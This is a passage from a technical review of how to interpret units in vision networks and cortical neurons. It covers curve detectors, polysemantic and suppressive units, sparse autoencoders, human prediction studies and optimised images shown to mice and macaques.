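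The strongest candidates for curvature detectors are therefore in the middle layers, although some units in other layers fit the formula better. If Pospisil and colleagues had used only the 362 shapes, they could have mistaken Conv2-113 for one of the best curvature detectors in the network. They could probably have caught the mistake without photographs by testing the unit on drawn arcs, like those used on InceptionV1, that included very large radii and straight edges.

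### Curve features spread over several units

InceptionV1's curve units leave gaps in the directions they cover, and the network may represent the missing directions with combinations of channels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers to find such combinations. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to directions in the gaps. Gorton confirmed this by testing the features on drawn curves of varying radius and orientation, the same kind used to test the original units.

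One of the channels that responds to curves in two directions split mainly into three features, one for each direction and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was an autoencoder error. Consistent with this, increasing the penalty on active features weakened it and strengthened the other two. The result covers only one channel and three penalty settings, and Gorton presents the paper as a set of examples rather than a systematic survey. The mixed3b autoencoder also used only the layer's 5 × 5 kernel branch. Later experiments showed that many features spread across several branches, although curve features were among the most concentrated in this one.

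Gorton (2024) used a second method to test how the features behave under rotation. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* describes a model trained to take mixed3b's response to a photograph and predict the layer's responses to versions of it at 16 rotations, with and without mirroring. Each feature has a separate pattern of channel activity for every version. The pattern repeated only after a full turn for a curve feature, but after a half-turn for a line feature. This matches the geometry of the two shapes, and the method required no drawings of curves. Another group of features formed a continuous range from corners to gentler dents, so the boundary between curve detectors and corner detectors may be partly a convention.

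*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that separate curve detectors, whether units or autoencoder features, are fragments of one continuous representation. It uses features that can each occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. One such feature stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its internal coordinates indicated the curve's orientation.

Separate detectors could arise from such a feature in a simple way. Suppose its two coordinates are cos θ and sin θ for a curve in direction θ. A unit that applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the two computes max(0, cos(θ − φ)), where φ depends on the weights. It has a broad tuning curve centred on φ, and ten units with different weights would look like ten curve detectors. The real units are more narrowly tuned. A negative bias could explain this, as could additional coordinates that vary faster with θ, such as cos 2θ. *Structuring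 Sparsity* reports such faster components. Activation maximisation on any one of the ten units would correctly show a curve in that unit's direction φ, but the image would not show that the same two coordinates also represent all the other directions.

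## Units with several preferred patterns or with suppressive ones

InceptionV1's double-curve channel responds to two patterns, both of them curves. Other polysemantic units respond strongly to things with nothing obvious in common, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers. A single picture of such a unit's preferred input can omit the second pattern or a *suppressive* pattern, which lowers the unit's response.

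### A unit that responds to either of two patterns

The *either-or unit* computes

r = max(0, g·x, h·x).

The unit responds to whichever of g and h the image contains more of. As with the earlier unit max(g·x, h·x), activation maximisation ends at ρg or ρh, depending on the starting noise, and either image gives a response of ρ.

The response-weighted average under white noise is a blend of both patterns. It equals the mean gradient divided by the mean response. The gradient is g when g·x is the largest of 0, g·x and h·x, and it is h when h·x is the largest. At least one of g·x and h·x is positive in three-quarters of noise images, so each is the largest in 3/8 of them. The mean response is 0.68, so the average is (0.375/0.68)(g + h), or 0.55(g + h). Scaled to length ρ, this blend is ρ(g + h)/√2, which contains only 0.71ρ of each pattern and so drives the unit to 71% of its maximum.

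A unit that adds its two inputs, max(0, g·x) + max(0, h·x), has an average in exactly the same direction as the either-or unit's. The covariance barely separates the two units either, with unusual eigenvalues of 1.71 and 0.69 for the either-or unit and 1.5 and 0.71 for the adding unit. Feeding the blend back into each unit does separate them. The adding unit responds with 1.41ρ, more than the ρ it gives for g alone, while the either-or unit responds less to the blend than to g.

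### Starting from groups of similar images

If different starting images lead to different patterns, a researcher can choose the starts deliberately. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, do this for an output unit of CaffeNet as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's class, and record the 4,096 responses to each one in a layer near the top of the network.
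2. Compress each list of responses to two numbers, so that photographs with similar responses lie close together on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

For a unit in a hidden layer, they cluster the 1,000 validation images or patches that activate it most, which is the top 2%.

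For the either-or unit, the patches in one cluster would share g, so their average would contain more g than h and the search would end at ρg. Another cluster would lead to ρh. The method can also find a pattern that produces a slightly weaker response, if it appears among the top images. A pattern that produces half the maximum response may not appear there.

The output unit for bell peppers gave separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. The unit for movie theatres gave both rows of seats and the outside of the building. Training pushes an output unit to respond to everything with its label, so this variety is unsurprising, and hidden units are more informative. Hidden units in the first two layers had no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, the images for one unit differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in deeper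 layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. Nguyen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such units are.

They also blended two photographs of the same class from different clusters into eight intermediate mixtures and optimised each one. The search usually ended at one kind of image or the other, rarely at a hybrid, much as it would for the either-or unit. But some starting images had no lasting effect. Images of stuffed or cut-open peppers turned into whole peppers, perhaps because the unit does not respond to the stuffing or because whole peppers are far more common in the training data.

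The optimised images keep the general colour layout of the averages they started from, so a blue background may come from the photographs rather than the unit's preference. Researchers also choose the number of clusters in advance. For one hidden unit near the top of the network, the optimised images combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the clusters were impure or the unit responds to underwater scenes in general.

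Clustering is still a standard way to look for several preferred patterns in one unit. *DUNE* (2026) clusters the positions where a unit responds most strongly, instead of whole images, so one image can contribute to several clusters. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the patches that activate a unit most strongly and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to describe each cluster in words.

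### Splitting a polysemantic channel

The clock and cauliflower example comes from *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). Channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both. Its MACO image shows cauliflower texture and pieces of clocks together, whereas the search for the either-or unit returns only one pattern, possibly because an objective covering many positions lets the search put a clock in one place and a cauliflower in another.

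Hesse and colleagues measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660, averaged over the photographs of each class. If channel 1660 detected one thing that clocks and cauliflowers share, the lists of contributions for the two classes should be similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions, was only 0.47. This is just under the threshold of 0.5 that the researchers had set for calling a channel polysemantic, so the label depends somewhat on the choice of threshold.

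They then made two copies of the channel and removed from each the incoming weights that mattered mainly for the other class. A third channel corrects for any double counting, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the polysemantic channels they found in that layer, the copies responded to their own class at 114% and 125% of the original channel's level, and their average responses to the other class were slightly negative. The MACO images for the two copies of channel 1660 showed clocks and cauliflowers more separately, though the clock image still had faint traces of cauliflower.

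Removing one set of weights left the other response almost intact, which is good evidence that the two responses depend on largely different paths through the network. But the procedure relies on class labels, so it suits late layers better than early ones, where a unit's patterns may not correspond to any class.

### Sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic unit may be one of several channels that share the work of representing many patterns. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*: the layer represents more patterns than it has channels, and each pattern corresponds to a combination of channels. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these combinations. If y is the list of a layer's responses at one position, the form in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) is, apart from notation,

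z = max(0, W(y − b)), ŷ = Dz + c.

The list z holds the activations of the new features and is longer than y. The autoencoder learns W, D, b and c. Training makes the reconstruction ŷ as close as possible to y, while a penalty on the sum of the entries of z keeps most of them at zero.

Suppose three patterns produce the responses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in two channels, so each channel responds to two patterns. An autoencoder with one feature per channel could represent the third response by activating both features at 1, for a total activation of 2. If it has a third feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can represent the same response by activating that feature alone at 1.41. The penalty favours the smaller total, so each pattern gets its own feature. But an image that contains the first two patterns together also gives (1, 1), and the autoencoder would represent it as the third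 pattern. The method therefore depends on most patterns rarely occurring together.

Each feature's activation is a function of the image, like a unit's response. Researchers can therefore optimise an image for the feature by passing the gradient back through the autoencoder and the network, or they can look up the photographs that activate it most.

Gorton did both for features in InceptionV1, and sampled photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the highest. One unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same orientation. Previous researchers had been unable to classify one unit in an earlier layer. The autoencoder split that unit into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns.

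*SALVE* trained an autoencoder on the final pooled responses of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes. Optimising an image for one feature turned noise into round objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. Another feature had top photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. The paper describes it as a tower detector, since the pumps were tall and column-shaped. Top photographs from unrelated classes are therefore not enough to show that a unit or feature is polysemantic.

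The paper also changed the network's weights to weaken the tower feature. Accuracy on petrol pumps fell, while accuracy on churches hardly changed, presumably because the network has other ways to recognise a church. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the feature had counted against that class. Neither the optimised image nor the top photographs could have shown these effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar top images do not establish that a feature influences the network's output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test.

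Top images are also hard to interpret if the feature does not correspond to any one place in the image, as *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* found in vision transformers. Hesse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an autoencoder only approximates the layer and does not explain what any individual unit does. A clear picture of a feature is evidence about a combination of channels. To learn from it what a particular unit detects, the researcher must also work out which features contribute to that unit.

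### A unit with a suppressive pattern

The *suppressed unit* computes

r = max(0, g·x − |k·x|).

The image 4g produces a response of 4, while 4g + 3k and 4g − 3k each produce only 1. Activation maximisation removes k from the image as it adds g, so it ends at ρg, the same image it returns for the plain unit max(0, g·x).

The response-weighted average under white noise is 1.51g. It contains no k because k and −k lower the response equally and so cancel. But the noise images that drive the unit tend to contain little of k or −k. Their variance along k falls from 1 to 0.29, and this low eigenvalue reveals the suppression. The variance along g also falls, to 0.42, but if the researcher first removes g from the images, as Schwartz and colleagues recommend, k is the only remaining direction with unusual variance.

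The average alone can sometimes reveal suppression. If k lowers the response but −k has no effect, the unit computes max(0, g·x − max(0, k·x)). Its average then points along 3g − k, while its optimised image is still ρg.

Another way to find k is to *minimise* the response. The search has to use the value before the ReLU. Among images of length ρ, the lowest value of g·x − |k·x| is −1.41ρ, at ρ(−g + k)/√2 or ρ(−g − k)/√2. The resulting image therefore shows k, but mixed with an equal amount of −g.

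The −g part is the reverse of the unit's preferred pattern, though it can be mistaken for a second suppressive pattern. The plain unit max(0, g·x) also has a minimised image, −ρg, even though it has no separate suppressive pattern. To isolate k, the researcher can hold g·x at a fixed positive value and search for the image that gives the lowest response.

### Suppression in InceptionV1

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, compared the photographs that most excite and most inhibit units in InceptionV1, measuring responses before the ReLU. In the first layer, as we would expect from −g, the inhibiting images were roughly the exciting ones with their colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, they saw no meaningful relation between the two sets.

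They checked this impression with 48 people and 15 features from each of three layers. The features were directions found by clustering the layer's responses, not single units. Participants saw six exciting images, then tried to pick out another exciting image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. Participants did well at finding the exciting image for all three layers, but found the inhibiting one significantly more often for the first layer than for the other two.

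Hamblin and colleagues argue that a very negative value means little by itself, because the ReLU discards it. Negative weights matter when an image would otherwise activate the unit. They therefore look for *maximally tense images*, which excite and inhibit the unit at the same time. For each image, they use attribution to find how much each response in the previous layer contributed, then add up the positive and negative contributions separately. For our image 4g + 3k, the totals would be 4 and 3.

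They applied this to channel 379, the curve unit. Some of its tense photographs were easy to interpret because they contained a suitable curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place. To interpret those, they optimised one image to reproduce the positive contributions and another to reproduce the negative ones, which separates the two influences within a single photograph.

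Superposition makes this method unreliable in deep layers. If two unrelated patterns share channels, a unit that detects one can receive positive contributions from the other, and some of its negative weights may exist only to cancel them. Hamblin and colleagues reproduced this in small networks that compute the absolute values of six inputs. Each input contributed only to its own output when the network had 12 hidden units, but with fewer units, inputs also made large positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs. In InceptionV1's deeper layers, many units had their largest contributions from the same photographs, as superposition would produce. A large negative contribution in these layers is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a suppressive pattern of its own.

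### Preferred and anti-preferred images in the visual cortex

Living neurons can fire at a moderate rate without a stimulus, so a suppressive image can lower that rate instead of having its effect hidden by a threshold. Neuroscientists use the term *dual-feature selectivity* when one specific kind of image excites a neuron and another specific kind suppresses it.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, measured the skewness of responses to photographs for 219 neurons in area V4 of two macaques. Skewness is near 0 if a neuron's responses extend about equally far above and below their mean, and higher if there is one long upper tail. The median was 0.87 for the V4 neurons and 2.06 for ResNet50 units in a middle layer after the ReLU.

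To find the extreme images, the researchers trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, ran it on 500,000 photographs and kept the ten or so with the highest and lowest predictions. They showed these to the monkeys in a later session, along with about 750 random photographs. For the median neuron, the typical response to the preferred images exceeded 98.5% of the responses to random photographs, while the typical response to the anti-preferred images exceeded only 5.5%. The anti-preferred images also lowered firing below its level for a blank grey screen, so a lack of image content can't explain the low responses. Real photographs suppressed the neurons more strongly than optimised images did, but both excited them about equally well.

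Using images from both ends of the response range helped to predict responses to other photographs. Gondur and colleagues trained a second, five-layer network to imitate each model neuron from a limited set of images. With fewer than about 5,000 images, a set split between preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than a random set, but a set of only one kind worked worse. With many more images, the random set worked best, as expected, because it matches the test images. Optimised images made a poor training set, probably because they were too similar to one another and too different from photographs. These comparisons used the model neurons because half a million photographs are too many to show a monkey.

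Two model neurons with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred images, so a neuron's anti-preferred pattern is not just the opposite of its preferred one. The suppressed unit, with its separate k, is therefore a better analogy for V4 neurons than the plain unit, with its −g.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, tested whether words can describe both kinds of pattern. They used models of 438 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 205 in V4, also from macaques. For each neuron, they selected the 15 most activating and 15 least activating photographs from a set of 1.2 million. A language model summarised what each group had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the summary. In V4, the pictures of preferred features drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs, and the pictures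 of suppressive features drove 97.6% below the 5th. Suppression was harder to describe in V1, where the pictures drove only 56% of neurons below the 5th percentile. The same models selected the photographs and judged the new pictures, so any systematic error in a model would affect both steps.

### How far this applies to artificial units

The ReLU makes the comparison between V4 neurons and artificial units less direct. A V4 neuron can fire less for a suppressive image than for a neutral one, but a ReLU unit outputs zero for both. A suppressive pattern affects the ReLU unit's output only when it appears with something that excites the unit. AlexNet's Conv2-113, with its preferred lines and suppressive texture, may be an example.

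Gondur and colleagues found that the difference from the brain grows with depth. In an early layer of ResNet50, the median skewness was 0.99, close to the 1.17 of V1 neurons. In a late layer it was 4.43, compared with 0.69 for neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system.

The result on prediction also holds for artificial units, though probably for a different reason. For 219 ResNet50 units and 2,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images gave much better predictions than preferred images alone, both before and after the ReLU. The mixture still helped when Gondur and colleagues raised the threshold until only 5% of photographs activated the unit. Nearly all images then give zero, so the lowest-ranked ones need not contain any suppressive pattern. To explain the benefit, they give the example of a unit that detects dogs. A network trained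 to predict its responses from dog images alone may learn small differences between breeds and never learn that the unit does not respond to cats and aeroplanes. Improved prediction is therefore not evidence that a unit has a specific suppressive pattern.

Two other results suggest that the low end of an artificial unit's range contains less useful information than that of a V4 model neuron. In one test, volunteers guessed which of two images would produce the larger response. They did best on V4 model neurons after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred examples, but did about as well on ResNet50 units with the preferred examples alone. In an object-recognition test, after the researchers removed the lower part of every response, matching the original accuracy took 2.5 times as many V4 model neurons but only 1.6 times as many ResNet50 units measured before the ReLU.

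A different architecture can preserve the negative part of a unit's weighted sum. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) describes a network in which each unit has two outputs, one for the positive part of the sum and one for the negative part, and later layers receive both. The paper shows the eight photographs that most strongly activated each output of two units in the second convolutional layer. One unit's outputs responded to edges of opposite contrast, and the other's to complementary colours or to foreground and background. For units like these, an image that minimises the weighted sum shows something that later layers can use, because it also maximises the second output.

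## How well each method predicts a unit's responses to new images

Someone who knows what drives a unit should be able to predict its response to an image they have never seen. Researchers have tested this with volunteers, mathematical proofs and living neurons. But many of the tests use only images that produce a unit's strongest or weakest responses, and good predictions for those don't guarantee good predictions for ordinary photographs, most of which produce responses in between.

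### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1, averaging each channel's response over all its positions. In a typical trial, the participant saw nine reference images that produce very high responses and nine that produce very low ones. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

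The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or images optimised with the channel objective of Olah and colleagues. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images. The table gives the share of correct answers, plus or minus two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Optimised | Photographs | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
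| First | nine highest, nine lowest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | near 50% |
| Second | nine highest, nine lowest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | – |
| Second | one highest | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | – |

Optimised images clearly helped participants predict a unit's responses, but photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because accuracy with optimised images differed by 10 percentage points between two experiments that presented them in the same way.

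People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, so inexperience does not explain the result. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret than for random channels, but with ten participants the difference was not significant.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain responses to natural images. They add that supporters of optimised images had seen not having to look natural as a strength, because it was supposed to let the images show the relevant feature more precisely. This reply is fair as a point about usefulness, but it doesn't explain why the photographs helped. A participant can match one picture of a dog to another without knowing which part of the dog matters to the channel.

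### Covering part of a photograph

A second experiment removes this shortcut by making both choices copies of the same photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a channel in InceptionV1 and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it lowered the response most in one copy and where it left the response highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher response.

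Optimised images ought to do well on this task, because activation maximisation is supposed to add only what raises the response.

The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions:

- nine optimised images gave 67 ± 4% correct answers;
- nine photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%;
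- no reference images gave 60 ± 3%.

Only the last condition differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also did the whole task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

People could evidently do part of the task without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered is correct about 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied area. The reference images therefore improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points over either rule.

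This result counts against the claim that optimised images give people a much better idea of what causes a response. It is weaker evidence about which kind of reference image is best, because the task makes differences between them hard to detect. A square that large cannot isolate a small feature, and in some pairs the two squares changed the response by similar amounts. Participants tended to do better when the two effects differed more. The photographs also all activated the channel very strongly, so the experiment tests whether people can locate the cause of a peak response, but not whether they can predict moderate responses.

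### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two different photographs on a much larger scale. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people for each unit. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly roughly 80% of the time for every network. They did worse with optimised images for every network on which these were tested. The researchers did not test optimised images on vision transformers, for which they knew of no generally accepted way to make them.

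None of the newer or larger networks had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), from 2014. Optimised images helped people significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, though still less than photographs did. The improvement is what one would expect if adversarial training removes some of the fine patterns that gradient ascent exploits.

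The researchers also tested less extreme photographs on two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the most extreme responses. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with optimised images. The researchers then tried the 95th and 85th percentiles, using only photographs as references, and accuracy fell further.

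A photograph at the 99th percentile still produces a stronger response than 99 in 100 others. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of responses has one peak and tapers off smoothly, so the highest responses do not form a separate cluster with a different cause, which would have made the test unfair. Accuracy with optimised images was already fairly low for these two networks before the change, so it could not fall much. Even so, the result suggests that people learn to recognise images near the top of a unit's range but learn little about the rest of it.

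Better optimised images might change this. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to evaluate images from VITAL and earlier methods. VITAL scored higher in all three parts of the study, with clear advantages for some animals, hamburgers and grand pianos. However, these scores measure how interpretable the images are, and a clear image may not help anyone predict a unit's response.

### Scoring units without people

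Human experiments are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program based on DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the reference images with very high and very low responses, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test photographs. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the program chooses correctly with probability

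p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α, the only parameter fitted to human data, controls the program's confidence. The probability p is above ½ when q⁺ resembles the high set, relative to the low set, more than q⁻ does. The *machine interpretability score* is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

For individual units, the score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. To test the score's predictions, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and showed them to 236 new participants. The high-scoring units were the easiest, the low-scoring ones were the hardest, and randomly chosen units fell in between.

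That is convincing evidence that the score predicts how well people do on this task. However, the program's only information about a unit is which photographs give extreme responses, and it succeeds by comparing their general appearance. A high score therefore doesn't mean that anyone knows which part of those photographs matters to the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have lower scores. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) later applied the same score to neurons recorded from the inferior temporal cortex as well as to image classifiers.

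### Networks altered to change their optimised images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered trained networks so that the optimised images showed something unrelated to what the units respond to in photographs.

One alteration adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during activation maximisation. Its output switches a unit between two behaviours, so the unit can respond to feathers in photographs while its optimised image shows a doughnut. The researchers altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 this way, and could make every unit's optimised image match another unit's or show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

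Their other alteration does not need a classifier, because optimised images usually produce much larger responses than any photograph. It adds a component that is inactive within the range of responses that photographs produce and dominates the response above that range. With this component added, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

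Both alterations show that an optimised image does not, by itself, constrain how a unit responds to photographs. Two networks can agree on almost every photograph and still have completely different optimised images. Someone could therefore alter a network to mislead an inspector who relied on such images, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be a realistic threat. The alterations are not evidence that optimised images are misleading in unaltered networks.

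### Different paths through an unaltered network

The same researchers tested whether something similar happens without tampering by comparing the activity that different images produce in each layer of a standard network. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, because both contain paws and whiskers. If the optimised image for the "cat" output shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of those units too. The researchers therefore used the similarity in activity between photographs of the same class as an upper limit, and the similarity between photographs of different classes as a baseline.

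Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes optimised images largely along different paths from those it uses for photographs. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

The finding is good evidence that an optimised image can produce a high output through unusual activity in earlier layers. It is less clear whether the image shows the wrong pattern. Regularisers only partly remove the unnatural textures and repeated motifs of optimised images, so early layers would respond differently to these images than to photographs even if the output unit relied on the same feature in both, such as whiskers. The comparison also depends on class labels, so it applies most directly to output units and less directly to units in middle layers, such as one that responds to curves.

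### What a maximum reveals about an unknown function

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* is a proof about what a researcher could learn from optimised images if the search always worked perfectly. Suppose a function f takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns a response between 0 and 1. The researcher learns the highest response, f_max, the lowest response, f_min, and one image that produces each. From these, the researcher tries to predict f(x) for every other image x, using any rule.

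One very simple rule is to predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image. Its error is never more than half the range between f_min and f_max. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better, even if the researcher also knows one of the following:

- f is a neural network;
- f is a neural network trained to minimise its error on a set of examples;
- f is made of flat pieces joined together, as every ReLU network is;
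- f never falls when a pixel gets brighter.

For any rule and any such f, another function of the same kind has the same two images and the same two responses, but the rule mispredicts its response to some image by at least half the range. The researcher also cannot be sure of telling whether a response is nearer to the maximum or the minimum, which is close to what the volunteers had to do. If f is convex (bowl-shaped), the guaranteed error may be smaller, but it is never below a quarter of the range.

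Two units can have the same maximising and minimising images and still respond differently to other images. For example, let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ be a unit's response to two pixels with values from 0 to 1, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the response is highest, at 1, when both pixels are 1, and lowest, at 0, when both are 0. But for the image (1, 0), a unit with weights 0.9 and 0.1 responds with 0.9, and a unit with weights 0.1 and 0.9 responds with 0.1.

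A researcher can reliably predict a unit's response, f, if f is constant or is a straight-line function of a single pixel. A researcher who knows that f changes slowly enough from one image to the next can also tell whether a response is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

### Whether real units are simpler than the theorem allows

The two-pixel example depends on which images the search allows. If we limit the image's length instead of its pixel values, as Erhan and colleagues did, and allow pixels darker than mid-grey, the optimised image for the same unit is ρw/‖w‖. This image gives the ratio of the two weights and the highest response gives their size, so activation maximisation describes the unit completely. The theorem's negative result for linear units therefore comes from the limit on pixel values and would not hold for a search at fixed contrast.

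The theorem may be too pessimistic even about deeper units, which are not linear. It covers every function of a given kind and every possible image, including functions that ordinary training would never produce and images that look like static. An unaltered network may have regularities that make its optimised images informative about how a unit responds to photographs. The volunteers who chose correctly 82% of the time must have relied on some such regularity, at least for extreme responses. However, training alone does not provide the guarantee, because the proof also covers networks that fit their training examples as well as possible. Anyone who relies on optimised images needs a further assumption about the unit, and ought to test that assumption.

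Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units closer to linear are easier to interpret. They started from a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1, ran activation maximisation, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. For a linear unit, it would not change at all. Units whose gradient changed direction less over the first two steps were easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Over all 512 steps the correlation was −0.13, which could easily be chance. The researchers call this very preliminary evidence. They suggest building networks whose structure makes optimised images reliable, for instance by rewarding linearity during training.

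### Optimised images shown to neurons in mouse V1

Researchers test optimised images on living neurons with the procedure that Ding and colleagues applied to invariances. They optimise an image for a model of the neuron, then show it to the animal. If the neuron responds strongly, the model's prediction has held for an image quite unlike the photographs it was trained on.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, tested optimised images on neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice. On the first day, they recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse while the animal saw about 5,000 photographs, and trained a convolutional network on the responses. They also trained a linear version of the network, which gives a linear receptive-field estimate for each neuron. They then optimised images for 150 neurons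 per mouse, matched all images in brightness and contrast, and showed them to the mice over the following days while recording the same neurons.

The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. The standard account of V1 predicts Gabor patterns, which are stripes that fade towards the edges. The table shows how many neurons responded more strongly to their optimised image than to four alternatives.

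| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Optimised image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive-field estimate | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cut to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncut | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

These comparisons all concern the peak response, and activation maximisation does better in each. The researchers chose neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well, so the proportions may not hold for V1 as a whole.

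Walker and colleagues also tested how well linear receptive-field estimates and optimised images predict neurons' ordinary responses. They used each estimate or optimised image as a linear filter, multiplying it by an image pixel by pixel and adding up the products, and compared the results with the neurons' recorded responses. The receptive-field estimates did better. That is unsurprising, because only the linear model was fitted to predict responses, but it shows that the image that drives a neuron most strongly can be a poor summary of how the neuron usually behaves.

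The same thing can happen in a very small artificial unit. Let

f(x) = g·x + 0.1(k·x)³.

In white noise, k·x is usually small, so its cube contributes little and the response depends mostly on g·x. The best linear description is g + 0.3k, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with the true responses. Among images of length 8, however, the cube dominates, and the input that produces the largest response is almost pure k. Its response is about 51, compared with about 9 for g + 0.3k at the same length. When this input is used as a linear filter on white noise, its predictions have a correlation of only 0.33 with the true responses.

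Responses near the peak are also rare. In the model's predictions, about 80 in 5,000 photographs (1.6%) produced more than half the response to a neuron's optimised image, and about 2 in 5,000 produced more than three-quarters of it. An optimised image therefore describes a part of the neuron's response range that photographs seldom reach. This is consistent with Gondur and colleagues' finding that optimised images made a poor training set for predicting responses to photographs.

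The full network predicted responses to both new photographs and optimised images fairly well. On the photographs it reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allows, and its predictions for the optimised images had an average correlation of 0.68 with individual responses. But the network contains far more information than any picture made from it, so its accuracy is not evidence that such a picture predicts responses well.

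### V4 and the inferior temporal cortex

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo ran a similar experiment in area V4 of macaques in 2019. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) reports that they predicted the recorded responses from a single layer of a deep network and generated images that drove activity in V4. Such results show that the model can find images that evoke strong responses, but they don't show how much those images reveal about a neuron's response to an ordinary scene.

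Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, tested both. They trained a model on recordings of more than 1,200 V4 neurons, using a layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For 55 neurons in one monkey, they made and showed the optimised images on the same day. They compared these with the seven patches that the model ranked highest among 5,000 new photographs, matched to the optimised image in size, position and contrast.

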